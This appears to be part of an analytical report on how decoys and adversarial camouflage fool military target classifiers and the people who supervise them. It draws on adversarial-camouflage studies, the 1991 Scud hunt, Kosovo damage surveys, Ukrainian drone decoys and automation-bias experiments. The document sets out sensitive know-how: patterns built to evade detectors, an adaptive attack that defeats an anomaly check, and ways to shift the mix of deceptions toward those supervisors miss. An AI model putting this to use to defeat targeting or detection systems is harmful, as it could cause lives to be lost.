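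Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, argues that the features that make an object stand out to people do not carry over to AI, and looks for the best trade-off between hiding from people and hiding from AI. The Dutch experiments suggest that this argument is too strong for ordinary colour matching, which worked on both. It fits the shape-breaking suit much better.

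Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, put the trade-off into the calculation that designs the pattern. Their system produces clothing meant to hide a person from drones, by minimising

total loss = detection loss + λ × naturalness loss

The detection loss is high when a detector draws a confident box labelled "person" in the right place. The naturalness loss is high when the colours differ from military ones such as jungle green and desert yellow, or when the pattern has too much or too little local contrast. Raising λ gives more weight to naturalness.

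In digital tests of the clothing, the detector it was designed to fool missed the person 93% of the time, and seven other detectors missed them between 40% and 96% of the time. In drone video, a printed shirt and trousers also hid the wearer from several detectors.

Yan and colleagues write that their method reduces human detection rates, but they did not test it on people. Their evidence is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64% to 75% when they included the naturalness loss. A soldier can match the colours around them and still stand out through their outline, shadow or, above all, movement. Yan and colleagues also do not report how much the more natural colours reduce the method's ability to fool automated recognition.

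*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did involve people. The researchers used an AI image editor to repaint vehicles in photographs in the style of their immediate surroundings or something common in that kind of scene, such as grass or a building. One detector's average precision fell from 85.6 to 15.0 on everyday photographs with vehicles repainted to match the immediate surroundings, and from 98.3 to 18.3 on aerial photographs.

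Participants saw the original photograph with a box around the vehicle, and versions edited by three methods. They picked the version whose style came closest to the surroundings or to the reference object. They chose the new method's version 53.1% of the time for surroundings and 85.3% of the time for reference objects, compared with a third for random picking. For vehicles in aerial photographs matched to their surroundings, which is probably the case closest to a drone operator's view, the new method's version was chosen only about as often as that of the better of the other two methods.

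Because the participants already knew where the vehicle was, their choices do not show whether they could have found it. In a second study, people picked the version that looked most natural, which again did not require them to search. The truck that best matches a meadow among three candidates can still be easy to recognize as a truck. That seems quite likely here, because the method deliberately preserves the pattern of light and dark that gives a vehicle its shape.

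People and machines might respond differently to repainted vehicles. When Fang and colleagues repainted vehicles without trying to fool a detector, its score fell only from 85.6 to 67.2 on everyday photographs and from 98.3 to 92.4 on aerial ones. Most of the drop from adversarial repainting therefore came from changes aimed at the detector, which have no known effect on people. The adversarial repainting also reduced multimodal language models' accuracy at telling whether an aerial picture contained a vehicle from 96% to about 11%. If people did better on the same pictures, these models' human-like errors on blurred photographs would not extend to deliberate attacks.

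A simple and convincing test would have participants search pictures under a time limit, with each picture containing an ordinary vehicle, a camouflaged one or none. Researchers would compare the participants' misses with the detector's on the same pictures, and could then calculate error consistency for the camouflage itself. Neither 2026 study did this, so claims that such patterns fool people remain unproven.

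### Pictures that only the machine recognises

People sometimes fail where the classifier succeeds. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed images as much as possible while keeping the model's label correct. An ordinary attack looks for a small change that makes the model wrong. Here the altered image x′ had to be at least a distance ε from the original x, while the model f still gave the true label y:

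distance(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

The model stayed 100% accurate and almost fully confident even when the object looked like coloured noise. Five participants who judged the same kind of images recognised 85% of the originals. But they recognised only about 8% of the most heavily altered images and answered "cannot tell" for 83% of them.

The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the 8% figure comes from 12 judgements. Borji calls it a pilot and relies mainly on a second network, which was not used to design the images, as a stand-in for people. That network's accuracy fell to 48.5%. Participants did about as badly with the same amount of random noise, so these images may not confuse people in any special way. They are unusual because one particular model can still classify them correctly.

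A supervisor shown such a picture would have a confident label but no way to check it, so they could only wrongly reject it or approve it without adding anything. Enemies have little reason to help a classifier recognise their vehicles, so this exact trick is unlikely on a battlefield. The same situation can arise without any trick, as when a classifier classifies a radar image that an untrained supervisor can't interpret, or detects someone in the bushes whom the human screeners missed.

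The experiment also showed that automatic safeguards can fail. Checks based on the model's confidence flagged none of the altered images. The Mahalanobis check for unfamiliar inputs flagged all of them in the main test, but none once the attack was adjusted to account for that check as well, even though people would have seen at once that something was wrong.

### What each kind of trick leaves for the supervisor

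| Kind of trick or difficulty | Classifier | Person | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch or garish pattern | Often fooled | Rarely fooled with more than a glimpse | Few tests on military images |
| Shape-breaking pattern at close range | Often fooled | Fooled less | Six participants and an old network |
| Colours that match the background | Fooled more often | Slower, and probably fooled more often | Participants knew someone was there |
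| Pattern aimed at both | Often fooled | Unknown | Nobody has tested whether people can find the target |
| Heavy blur | Often fails | Fails less often | Everyday objects only |
| Heavy noise fitted to one model | Not fooled | Usually fails | Five participants and tiny images |

These experiments do not include good decoys, which copy the shape and parts that people rely on. They also do not include the outside information that a supervisor would probably need to recognise a decoy.

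Human review is therefore most effective against tricks that exploit a quirk of the software. Requiring sensors to agree also works best against these tricks, so the supervisor of a weapon with two good sensors may have fewer chances to catch the errors that people spot easily.

An enemy can also change the mix of deceptions. Suppose supervisors notice 95% of the patches that fool a classifier but only 20% of the vehicles that it misses under well-matched netting. If 60 of the classifier's 100 errors come from patches and 40 from netting, supervisors can correct 65. If the enemy learns that supervisors tend to notice patches and shifts the mix to 20 errors from patches and 80 from netting, they can correct only 35. A catch rate measured against one mix of deceptions may therefore be a poor guide to the rate against another, even when neither the supervisors nor the classifier has become worse.

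## What decoys have done to human-directed attacks in war

Those experiments leave out good decoys, which armies have long used in war. After the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo war of 1999, investigators compared pilots' claims of destroyed targets with the evidence on the ground. Aircrews identified these targets themselves, so the results show how people cope with decoys when no classifier suggests an answer.

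### The hunt for Scud launchers

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, which are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. It launched them from heavy trucks that drove into hiding soon afterwards. Aircrews from the American-led coalition reported destroying about 80 of these mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), quoted in PBS Frontline's *weapons*, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. The crews had usually hit something, but most and perhaps all of these objects seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers on the aircraft's sensors.

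The total of 100 kills should have raised doubts, because it was nearly three times the number of mobile launchers Iraq was thought to have. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study, reports that American intelligence estimated that number at 36 at the start of the war. The estimate was probably too low. Commanders publicly claimed only 16 kills, Time reported, but they couldn't later support even that many. UN inspectors found up to 19 launchers after the war. Iraq said it had scrapped others itself, and nobody had evidence to disprove this.

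Iraq had good decoys, some of them from East Germany, and the fixed launch sites that the coalition bombed on the first night were decoys too. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) attributes the many false targets both to decoys and to Iraq's habit of operating launchers among many other vehicles. If an area contains 20 launchers and 400 trucks that look the same on a night-time sensor, a crew will pick a launcher about once in 21 attacks, even if the enemy has no decoys. The Scud hunt is therefore strong evidence that people attack the wrong vehicles, but it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the decoys caused.

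The crews had very little information for identifying targets. More than 80% of the launches happened at night. On 42 occasions, crews already in the air saw a launch, but in only eight could they locate the target well enough to release weapons. According to the survey, the infrared and radar signatures of some tanker trucks were impossible to distinguish from a launcher's. In signal detection theory, the ability to tell targets from non-targets is measured by d′, and the crews' d′ was close to 0. Analysts who later reviewed other imagery and a limited amount of gun-camera film concluded that many reported kills were similar-looking vehicles, so a person with more time and more pictures may have been able to spot some of the mistakes.

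Crews also had a reason to attack on weak evidence. The US Department of Defense's *SCUD OXIDIZER INCIDENTS* describes "enormous pressure" on American forces to deal with the Scuds, because Washington feared that Arab countries might leave the coalition if Israel retaliated. When missing a launcher seems far worse than bombing a truck, a loose criterion for attacking is best, although this calculation leaves out the harm to the truck's driver.

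Reviewers disagree about whether the hunt still slowed Iraq's missile launches. The launch rate fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to 1.5 a day over the rest of the war, and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the air attacks might have contributed. The RAND study notes that launches rose again in the last week. They also disagree about western Iraq, where the hunt was most intense. The agency reports that the west's share of launches kept shrinking, while the RAND study finds that after the first week Iraq fired at Israel about as often as at the Arab states. If the attacks did slow the launches, bombing the wrong truck may have had some military value, because it could have persuaded a nearby launcher crew to stay hidden.

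### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO aircraft attacked Yugoslav forces for 11 weeks. Pilots claimed hits on 1,955 of about 3,000 missions over Kosovo, according to CBS News (1999). NATO later lowered its totals because some pilots had hit the same target more than once and others had hit decoys. The Independent reported that 35 experts visited 429 locations that July to see what was left.

| Type of target | NATO's claim at the end of the war | NATO's count in September 1999 | Wrecks found |
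|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 110 | 93 | 26 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 210 | 153 | 12 |
| Artillery and mortars | 449 | 389 | 20 |

The first two figures for wrecks come from a British minister's written answer in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament. The third comes from a draft of the survey that leaked to Newsweek, which accused the US Air Force of a cover-up. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, reported that the draft logged 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 NATO had "confirmed". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* takes the Air Force's side. It calls the document a working draft and quotes General John Corley, who led the official assessment, denying that anyone had suppressed a report.

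The two sides were closer on the number of wrecks than the headlines suggested. Newsweek counted 14 tanks, and the 26 wrecks in the minister's answer were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. They disagreed mainly about attacks that left no wreck. Corley argued that the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged vehicles, but the survey team found no drag marks, and the Yugoslav army had few transporters that could move a tank. John Barry, who co-wrote the Newsweek article, objected in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that Corley's team had made a case for only 77 tank kills and had reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate kills.

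Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations list 1,025 tanks for 1999 and 1,016 for 2000. That drop of nine is smaller than the 14 tank wrecks found on the ground, so the declarations can't be a complete record of what the bombing destroyed.

NATO's analysis identified few strikes on decoys. Pilots had reported 181 strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO matched 26 of them to wrecks, accepted 67 without wrecks on evidence from several sources, counted 19 as duplicate reports and could not confirm 60. Only nine, or 5%, were known to have hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share rises to 38%. If the 67 accepted without wrecks did too, it reaches 75%, although some of those weapons must have missed or caused damage that crews could repair. Dejevsky describes fakes made of logs on lorry wheels and a false bridge that aircraft hit repeatedly, but NATO's figures are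 far too uncertain to show that decoys took most of the bombs.

NATO's method could also have counted hits on good decoys as hits on real targets. It accepted a strike if at least two sources, such as a pilot's report and cockpit video, indicated a hit on what appeared to be a valid target. A convincing dummy would pass this test because it would look real both to the pilot and on video. The second source helps only if it can detect something the first cannot, such as wood splinters on the ground.

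Some pilots recognised decoys. One pilot, who attacked Yugoslav forces and later helped NATO present its revised figures, recalls in NDU Press (2019) that the number of decoys grew as the war went on. Lists of claimed kills omit decoys that pilots identified and left alone.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia's decoy drones can work even when Ukrainian crews know that many of the drones are unarmed, because the crews still have to shoot at each one. Russia launches foam Gerberas and wooden Parodiyas along with its armed Shahed drones. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a reflector that gives a small object a strong radar echo. Maurin writes that the echo is close enough to an armed Shahed's for defenders to treat the decoy as a threat.

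If an interceptor always hits, the defender should fire when

probability that the drone is armed × damage it would do > cost of the interceptor

Maurin gives the price of Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone as $2,500. If half of the incoming drones are armed, firing a Sting is worthwhile whenever an armed drone would do more than $5,000 of damage, which is nearly always. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while Western interceptor missiles cost from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. For a $1 million missile to be worth firing, the damage would have to exceed $2 million. A supervisor who correctly identifies a decoy may save $1 million if the crew would have fired that missile, but only $2,500 if it would have fired a Sting. Cheap interceptors make decoys less effective even if nobody gets better at recognising them, though each decoy still takes up a crew's time.

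The decoys' current share is hard to establish. Besides the media reports of 50%, Maurin links to an earlier estimate of about 40% from Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman. Official nightly counts usually combine propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys, as in NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). But Ukraine counts jet-powered Shaheds separately, so the decoys' share can't be larger than that of all the other drones. In the week of 22–28 November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,960 drones, including 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The other drones made up only about 43%, so decoys must have been less than half of the total that week.

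It is possible, but unlikely, that decoys made up half of Russia's drones in November as a whole. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) gives a total of 6,421 Russian drones, about 44% of them jet-powered. If none of the jet-powered drones were decoys, almost nine in ten of the slower drones would have had to be unarmed for decoys to reach half of the total.

Russia has also begun to arm one of its decoys, the Gerbera. The Gerbera-2 is a larger version with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres, according to Ukrainian military intelligence (Rushton, 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*). It also has a rear-facing camera to detect approaching interceptors. Defenders who had trained their crews or software to ignore anything that looked like a Gerbera might now let a warhead through.

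Interception rates are a poor measure of whether the decoys work. In the same November week, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and shot down or jammed 91% of the other drones. Every decoy that Ukraine shot down raised the 91%, even though the decoy was meant to draw fire. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jets got past the defences, compared with about 70 of the others. Video doesn't solve the problem, because footage of a hit may not show whether the drone was armed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) states that video confirms all 408,000 hits it counts for the year, but its breakdown lists only fixed-wing drones, multirotors and Shahed types, with no category for decoys.

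### Dummies beside hidden weapons

A dummy on the ground has to fool someone, at least briefly. In December 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published video of a dummy Kozerog, a mobile launcher, that its drone operators had found at a Russian position. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes how Russian troops leave the dummy where a drone will see it and hide the real weapon nearby under much better camouflage. After the real weapon fires, Ukrainian operators search for it and may find the dummy first. In another case, Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a separate shelter.

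The dummy works if the operators stop searching once they have found something that explains the shot, even if a longer inspection would expose it. Software that scans every frame might help because it would not stop after its first detection. But it would still have to detect the well-hidden tank, and camouflage sharply lowered the detector's score in the tests by Stein and colleagues.

Some dummies may now be meant to fool the software itself. In November 2026, UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026) reported that Russian troops were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, carried the same story with a picture credited to a Telegram channel. According to the summary, AI "could" mistake a mannequin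 for a soldier and waste ammunition on it, but this is a prediction, not a report of a strike. A picture of a mannequin in a trench also can't establish whether it was meant to deceive software or people, since a tired drone pilot might fall for it too.

### How operators expose a dummy

The fullest account of how operators recognise dummies comes from a Russian state newspaper, which has an interest in making Russian crews look skilled. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Без права на ошибку* (2026) profiles a drone unit whose commander had just received a medal. Its operators look for signs that people are using a position: footpaths leading to it, heat from a generator, the glint of a tablet screen at night, or a drone taking off. They attack when several point to the same spot. According to Ukraine's 42nd Brigade, another clue is that a dummy may be suspiciously easy to see.

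These checks need different amounts of time. A thermal camera shows a running generator at once. A path takes a while to form, but after that a single picture can reveal it. Operators can see a drone launch only if they are watching when it happens. Neither the newspaper nor the brigade's spokesman says how long operators usually watch before they decide.

A simple calculation suggests that waiting for activity can be slow. Suppose a real position shows activity at random, once every four hours on average, and a dummy never does. The chance of seeing nothing at a real position for t hours is e^(−t/4). If the odds start out even, an hour without activity leaves a 44% chance that the position is real, and it takes about 12 hours to bring that down to 5%. A crew might watch a dugout for that long, but it could not wait that long with a launcher like those Iraq used in 1991, whose crews could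 set up and fire in under half an hour.

The enemy can also copy the signs. A soldier who runs a generator beside the dummy and walks to it every morning would supply the heat and the path, at some personal risk. Poor concealment can also mislead operators, because if they come to assume that anything in plain view is fake, a real launcher may be fairly safe in the open.

A strike on a dummy doesn't always mean that the crew was fooled. The Russian unit saves known dummies for target practice. A recruit flies a captured drone in search of soldiers and, if none appear before the battery runs low, attacks a dummy instead. A video of a drone blowing up a plywood vehicle might therefore show a trainee following instructions, so counting every such video as a successful deception will overstate how often crews are fooled.

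### Why the record gives no catch rate

The reviews of 1991 and 1999 started from attacks that crews had reported as hits, so they cover false targets that people approved but not those they rejected. Suppose all 80 launchers that aircrews claimed in Iraq were decoys or trucks. If the crews had also examined 800 other false targets and left them alone, they would have judged 91% of the false targets correctly. If they had left only 20 alone, the figure would be 20%, and the survey's findings are consistent with both cases.

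Reports from Ukraine have a different bias, which can make decoys look less effective than they are. A brigade that spots a dummy can publish the video the same day, but a crew that is fooled may report a destroyed launcher and never learn of its mistake. The side that built the dummy has good reason to keep quiet so that it can use the trick again. Suppose 60 of 100 dummies fool the enemy, but the public learns of only 5% of these successes and 30% of the failures. The public would then hear of three successes and 12 failures, and dummies would seem to work 20% of the time instead of 60%. The bias can also run the other way, since an army may boast about its decoys after a war and companies that sell them will want to publicise their successes.

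Even an accurate human error rate would not show how a classifier would have judged the same objects. If a launcher and a tanker truck gave the same signature, as some did in Iraq, software using the same sensors could not have told them apart any better than the crews did. It is harder to predict how a classifier would have judged the logs on wheels in Kosovo. It might have rejected them because they lacked some detail of a real vehicle, or accepted them because their outline was roughly right.

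Even Maurin, a decoy developer, presents the effect of decoys on classifiers only as a proposal. A new decoy may fool a classifier only during a brief "window of first exposure", before engineers train the classifier on confirmed examples. Maurin also hypothesizes that a decoy the software eventually rejects could still use up computing capacity or an analyst's attention.

Armed forces may already have much of the data needed to compare human operators directly with a classifier. NATO collected cockpit video of some strikes in Kosovo and later visited the places its pilots had attacked, and Ukraine has a far larger and newer archive of drone footage. Researchers could run a current classifier on recordings of objects that someone later identified on the ground, then show the same clips to trained operators under a time limit. They would need to include real weapons, harmless vehicles and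 dummies that crews had not attacked, or they would repeat the bias of the earlier reviews. The results would show how often the same decoys fool both people and the classifier, at least among decoys that someone later discovered.

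## Whether supervisors notice when the classifier is wrong

Someone who would recognise a dummy launcher in an unmarked recording might still approve it if a classifier has already labelled it a launcher. Researchers have studied this effect for decades by giving people a machine's suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong, and measuring how people respond. Most of the military experiments use cues, which are marks on a display where the machine has detected a possible target.

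### Searching radar images for a launcher

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment in which twelve observers tried to find a Scud launcher in radar images that an F-15 had collected over Florida. Every image contained a real launcher about 13 metres long, a nine-metre truck that resembled it, and a smaller communications van. The observers saw 180 images with cues and the same 180 without. The cues were four white boxes marking the places that a detection algorithm had ranked as most likely to contain a target. Observers could switch the boxes off or choose a spot outside them.

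The observers found the launcher in 79% of images whether or not they had the cues, but the cues raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. These averages hide large differences. The algorithm marked the launcher in two-thirds of the images, and in the other 60, all four of its boxes were false alarms.

| Cues | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All sites |
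|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four boxes, all false | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and truck marked | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| All three vehicles marked | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

When every box was false, accuracy fell to 71%, and correct answers took 8.3 seconds on average instead of 5.5. The false boxes misled nobody on open ground, where the launcher was easy to see, but accuracy dropped at the two sites with trees, where observers needed the most help.

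The false cues may not explain the whole drop. The 79% covers all 180 images, whereas the 71% covers only the 60 in which the algorithm missed every vehicle, and those may have been harder for people too. The open-ground results suggest that the sets of images differed in difficulty. Accuracy there was lower with all three vehicles marked than with no cues, which correct cues are unlikely to have caused. A fairer test would compare accuracy on the same 60 images with and without the false boxes.

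Observers were slightly less confident when every box was false (3.9 on average) than when they had no cues (4.1). The overall rise in confidence with cues came from images in which the algorithm had marked the launcher. Observers therefore seem to have sensed that the images with only false boxes were difficult, but many still chose the wrong spot. If supervisors react the same way, low confidence could be a useful reason to ask for a second opinion.

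See and colleagues also describe a 1986 radar experiment in which people without cues designated the right target 67% of the time. An automatic screener raised this to 90% when it produced one false alarm per image, but gave no benefit when it produced three. If decoys have the same effect as ordinary false alarms, an enemy might cancel the benefit by adding a couple of cheap decoys to each scene, even if every supervisor can tell that some of the cues are wrong.

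Look-alike vehicles alone may do little harm. See, Schneider and Kuperman (*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, 1998) showed ten operators 1,560 simulated radar images with up to four cargo trucks and no machine cues. The trucks did not affect accuracy, although decisions took longer when two or three were present. The researchers suspected that the trucks did not look enough like the target launcher to confuse anyone, so the result is weak evidence about good decoys.

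### Following a cue to the wrong object

People have good reason to follow cues, which usually save time and prevent mistakes. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had people search a room for a particular object while wearing a headset that overlays graphics on their view. An arrow that always pointed to the right object cut the average search time from 10.2 seconds to 4.9 and the error rate from 19% to 7%.

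In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) then tested what happens when some cues are wrong. They gave 56 students five seconds to study a picture of an object made of toy bricks, then asked them to find it in a room with 48 such objects. The headset showed an arrow, a map, a picture of the target or no cue. For half of the students, a similar object replaced the target in 17% of trials. The arrow pointed to the substitute, and the right answer was to report that the target was absent. The substitute works much like a decoy, since it resembles the target and the machine marks it as the target.

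Students using the arrow were right 89% of the time when it pointed to the real target, but only 13% when it pointed to the substitute. Their instructions had included a warning, in capital letters, that the cues might not be perfectly reliable. Accuracy with the picture cue fell much less, from 80% to 43%.

The picture cue still showed the true target during the traps, so students could compare it with the object in front of them, whereas those using the arrow had to rely on memory. This suggests giving supervisors a reference image of a real launcher beside each proposed target. However, the image could slow them down, since students took longer with the picture than with no cue.

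Students were also slow to reject the arrow's choice. Those who correctly reported a missing target had to search the whole room to be sure it was absent, and took 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who were fooled. A supervisor's task is easier in this respect, because rejecting a decoy only requires judging one object.

The 13% figure is limited evidence because it comes from 28 students who each saw two such traps, and because some of them might have chosen the substitute without an arrow. Unaided accuracy was 65%, but that combines ordinary trials with traps, so it doesn't show how often people with no arrow chose the substitute.

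Even with these failures, the arrow improved accuracy overall. If e is the share of trials on which the cue is wrong, then

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy when the cue is right + e × accuracy when it is wrong

At an error rate of 17%, the arrow gives 76%, compared with 74% for the picture and 65% for no cue. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, the picture would do better than the arrow once more than 23% of cues were wrong, and the arrow would become worse than no cue at about 32%. An enemy can raise the error rate by using more decoys, so a display that performs best in peacetime trials could perform worst in a war unless supervisors notice the extra errors and rely on the display less.

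According to Warden and colleagues, an earlier study found the same pattern in soldiers as in students. It compared an arrow in a headset with a cue on a hand-held display. Both pointed to the wrong object 15% of the time. The headset arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong.

Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, found that people followed wrong cues in three further experiments, on a desktop screen, in a headset and in virtual reality. Some participants saw two cues together, one giving the general direction and the other marking the exact spot. This pairing helped people more than a single cue did, but it also led to slightly more errors on trials with wrong cues when the three experiments were pooled.

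A false cue also seems to do more harm than a missing one. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), 140 students and online workers marked tanks in pictures of grassland. One group's software left some tanks unmarked, while the other's put tank symbols over some houses. The share of correct cues varied from 25% to 100%. At the same overall reliability, false symbols hurt performance more than missing ones, and unreliable cues did more harm when the vehicles were far away. False symbols may do more harm because they draw attention to the wrong place, whereas a person who gets no cue can still search normally.

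Participants' ratings of trust and workload changed less than their performance did. A commander who asks supervisors whether they still trust the software may therefore learn too late that it is misleading them. A house doesn't look much like a tank, though, so a convincing decoy could harm performance more than the false symbols in this experiment did.

### Missing what the cue does not mark

Cues can also make people overlook other objects. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, half of them military, search for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain shown on the walls of a room. While searching, the participants also watched a gauge on a simulated helmet display. An arrow pointed to every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers.

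On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier. It stood out more from the background than the other targets did, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority. Participants found nearly all of the ordinary targets. They reported the device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but 53% when it was near a tank marked with an arrow.

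Part of this gap comes from the rules of the experiment. Participants could report only one object per trial, so anyone who reported the tank could not report the device. The arrow also led participants to the tank quickly, which left less time to notice anything else. A real supervisor could keep looking after finding the tank, but might not if new targets were waiting.

Later experiments give weaker evidence for this effect, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. Warden included an important but less expected target in all three experiments, and people missed it slightly more often when a cue marked something else. Warden pooled data from about 120 participants and estimated that the effect of cues on the miss rate was between a fall of one percentage point and a rise of ten. If cues had no effect, chance alone would about one time in seven produce a difference at least as large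 as the one observed. Few trials included the important target, so a moderate effect remains possible.

People may fixate less on what a system marks when its cues are imperfect. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that people noticed more unexpected targets near a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable. Perhaps they looked around more because they had learned not to depend on the cues. If so, supervisors of a classifier that works almost perfectly in ordinary conditions may be less likely to notice a vehicle it misses.

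### When errors are rare or conditions change

In all of these experiments, participants met errors or unexpected targets far more often than many supervisors would. That matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The searchers missed 7% of tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

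If the same happens with decoys, an experiment in which half the launchers are fake will make supervisors look better than they would be in a war with few fakes. The exact percentages may not apply to supervisors, because these participants searched without a classifier. A supervisor also has to overcome the classifier's suggestion, which could make rare errors even harder to catch.

*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), by the same group, gives a reason for the misses. People searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. When these weapons were rare, people could tell them from other objects about as well as when they were common, but were less willing to report one. This fits the signal-detection account of why a supervisor would approve nearly everything when the classifier's errors are rare.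 It also gives some hope that supervisors could catch more errors, because willingness to report is easier to change than the ability to tell objects apart.

People's knowledge of AI affects how readily they accept its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security identification task, with advice from either an AI or a person. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge showed the most automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make some supervisors too trusting, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

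In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied on a machine-learning model more when the cases differed from its training data, possibly because unfamiliar cases are also hard for people, who then turn to the model for help. Similarly, a supervisor who has only seen vehicles in the desert might rely more on the classifier in a snowy forest, where it is less reliable.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) gives slightly more support for human review. The study used three prediction tasks, two about reoffending and one about guessing a person's profession from a biography. People with AI advice still tended to do worse than the AI alone, but the gap was smaller on unfamiliar data. Human involvement can therefore become relatively more valuable in new conditions simply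 because the machine gets worse. The tasks used written information instead of images, so they are only indirect evidence about target recognition.

### Remedies and their evidence

One way to protect a supervisor's judgement is to show them the picture before the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, in an experiment with 199 participants. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so supervisors might resist or bypass them.

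Supervisors could write down their own label for each target before seeing the classifier's, then investigate any disagreement. At ten seconds per target, 5,000 targets a day would take about 14 hours of work, which two people could do. This can help only if the supervisor would have recognised a decoy without the classifier's suggestion. If the decoy fools people on sight, they will write down the wrong label and then see the same label from the classifier, which might make them even more confident.

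General warnings have not worked well. Students in the experiment by Warden and colleagues knew that cues could be wrong but followed most of the false arrows. Chiang and Yin, however, reduced overreliance on a model in unfamiliar cases by making people aware that it may perform differently on different data. Letting people see how the data and the model's performance varied did not seem to help. A supervisor may therefore benefit more from a plain message, such as "the software has little experience with snow", than from a chart.

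A warning about a particular image could be more useful, because the supervisor would know where to spend time. It would have to come from an anomaly detector, which is likely to miss good decoys. Supervisors might then take the absence of a warning as evidence that a decoy is real. A trial of such warnings should measure how supervisors treat decoys that trigger no warning, as well as those that do.

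More elaborate explanations are not a reliable alternative. Liu and colleagues let participants explore how changes to a case would affect the AI's prediction. Participants found the advice more useful, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases.

Designers have also tried to make cues less conspicuous, so that they distract less from everything else. A US Army team tested this with 40 soldiers in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). The soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality and had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether an approaching soldier was friend or enemy. The display marked the approaching soldier with a yellow box or a soft yellow glow, or not at all. It also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians nearby.

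Neither kind of mark clearly changed how often the soldiers confused friend and enemy, probably because the marks did not show which was which. The soldiers reported more frustration with the glow than with no marks, and some said it hurt their eyes. They also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window, and they did so 87.5% of the time, with no overall difference between displays. But the civilian appeared on about 80% of trials, so the soldiers knew to expect one. The experiment does not support softer marks, but it was a weak test of whether they help people notice something unexpected.

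Another approach is to check whether the supervisor has looked at the right things. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 people, most of them military students, directed three drones to protect a simulated convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and the display alerted them if they had not looked at an important event within three seconds. They performed better with the alerts, although 88% said they had not noticed them.

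Those alerts depended on the computer having already detected an important event, so they could not reveal a classifier's mistake. The eye tracker might still help if software blocked approval until the supervisor had looked at the area around the target, where a lack of tracks or supply trucks might reveal a decoy. The experiment did not test this, and a supervisor could look at the area without noticing what is absent.

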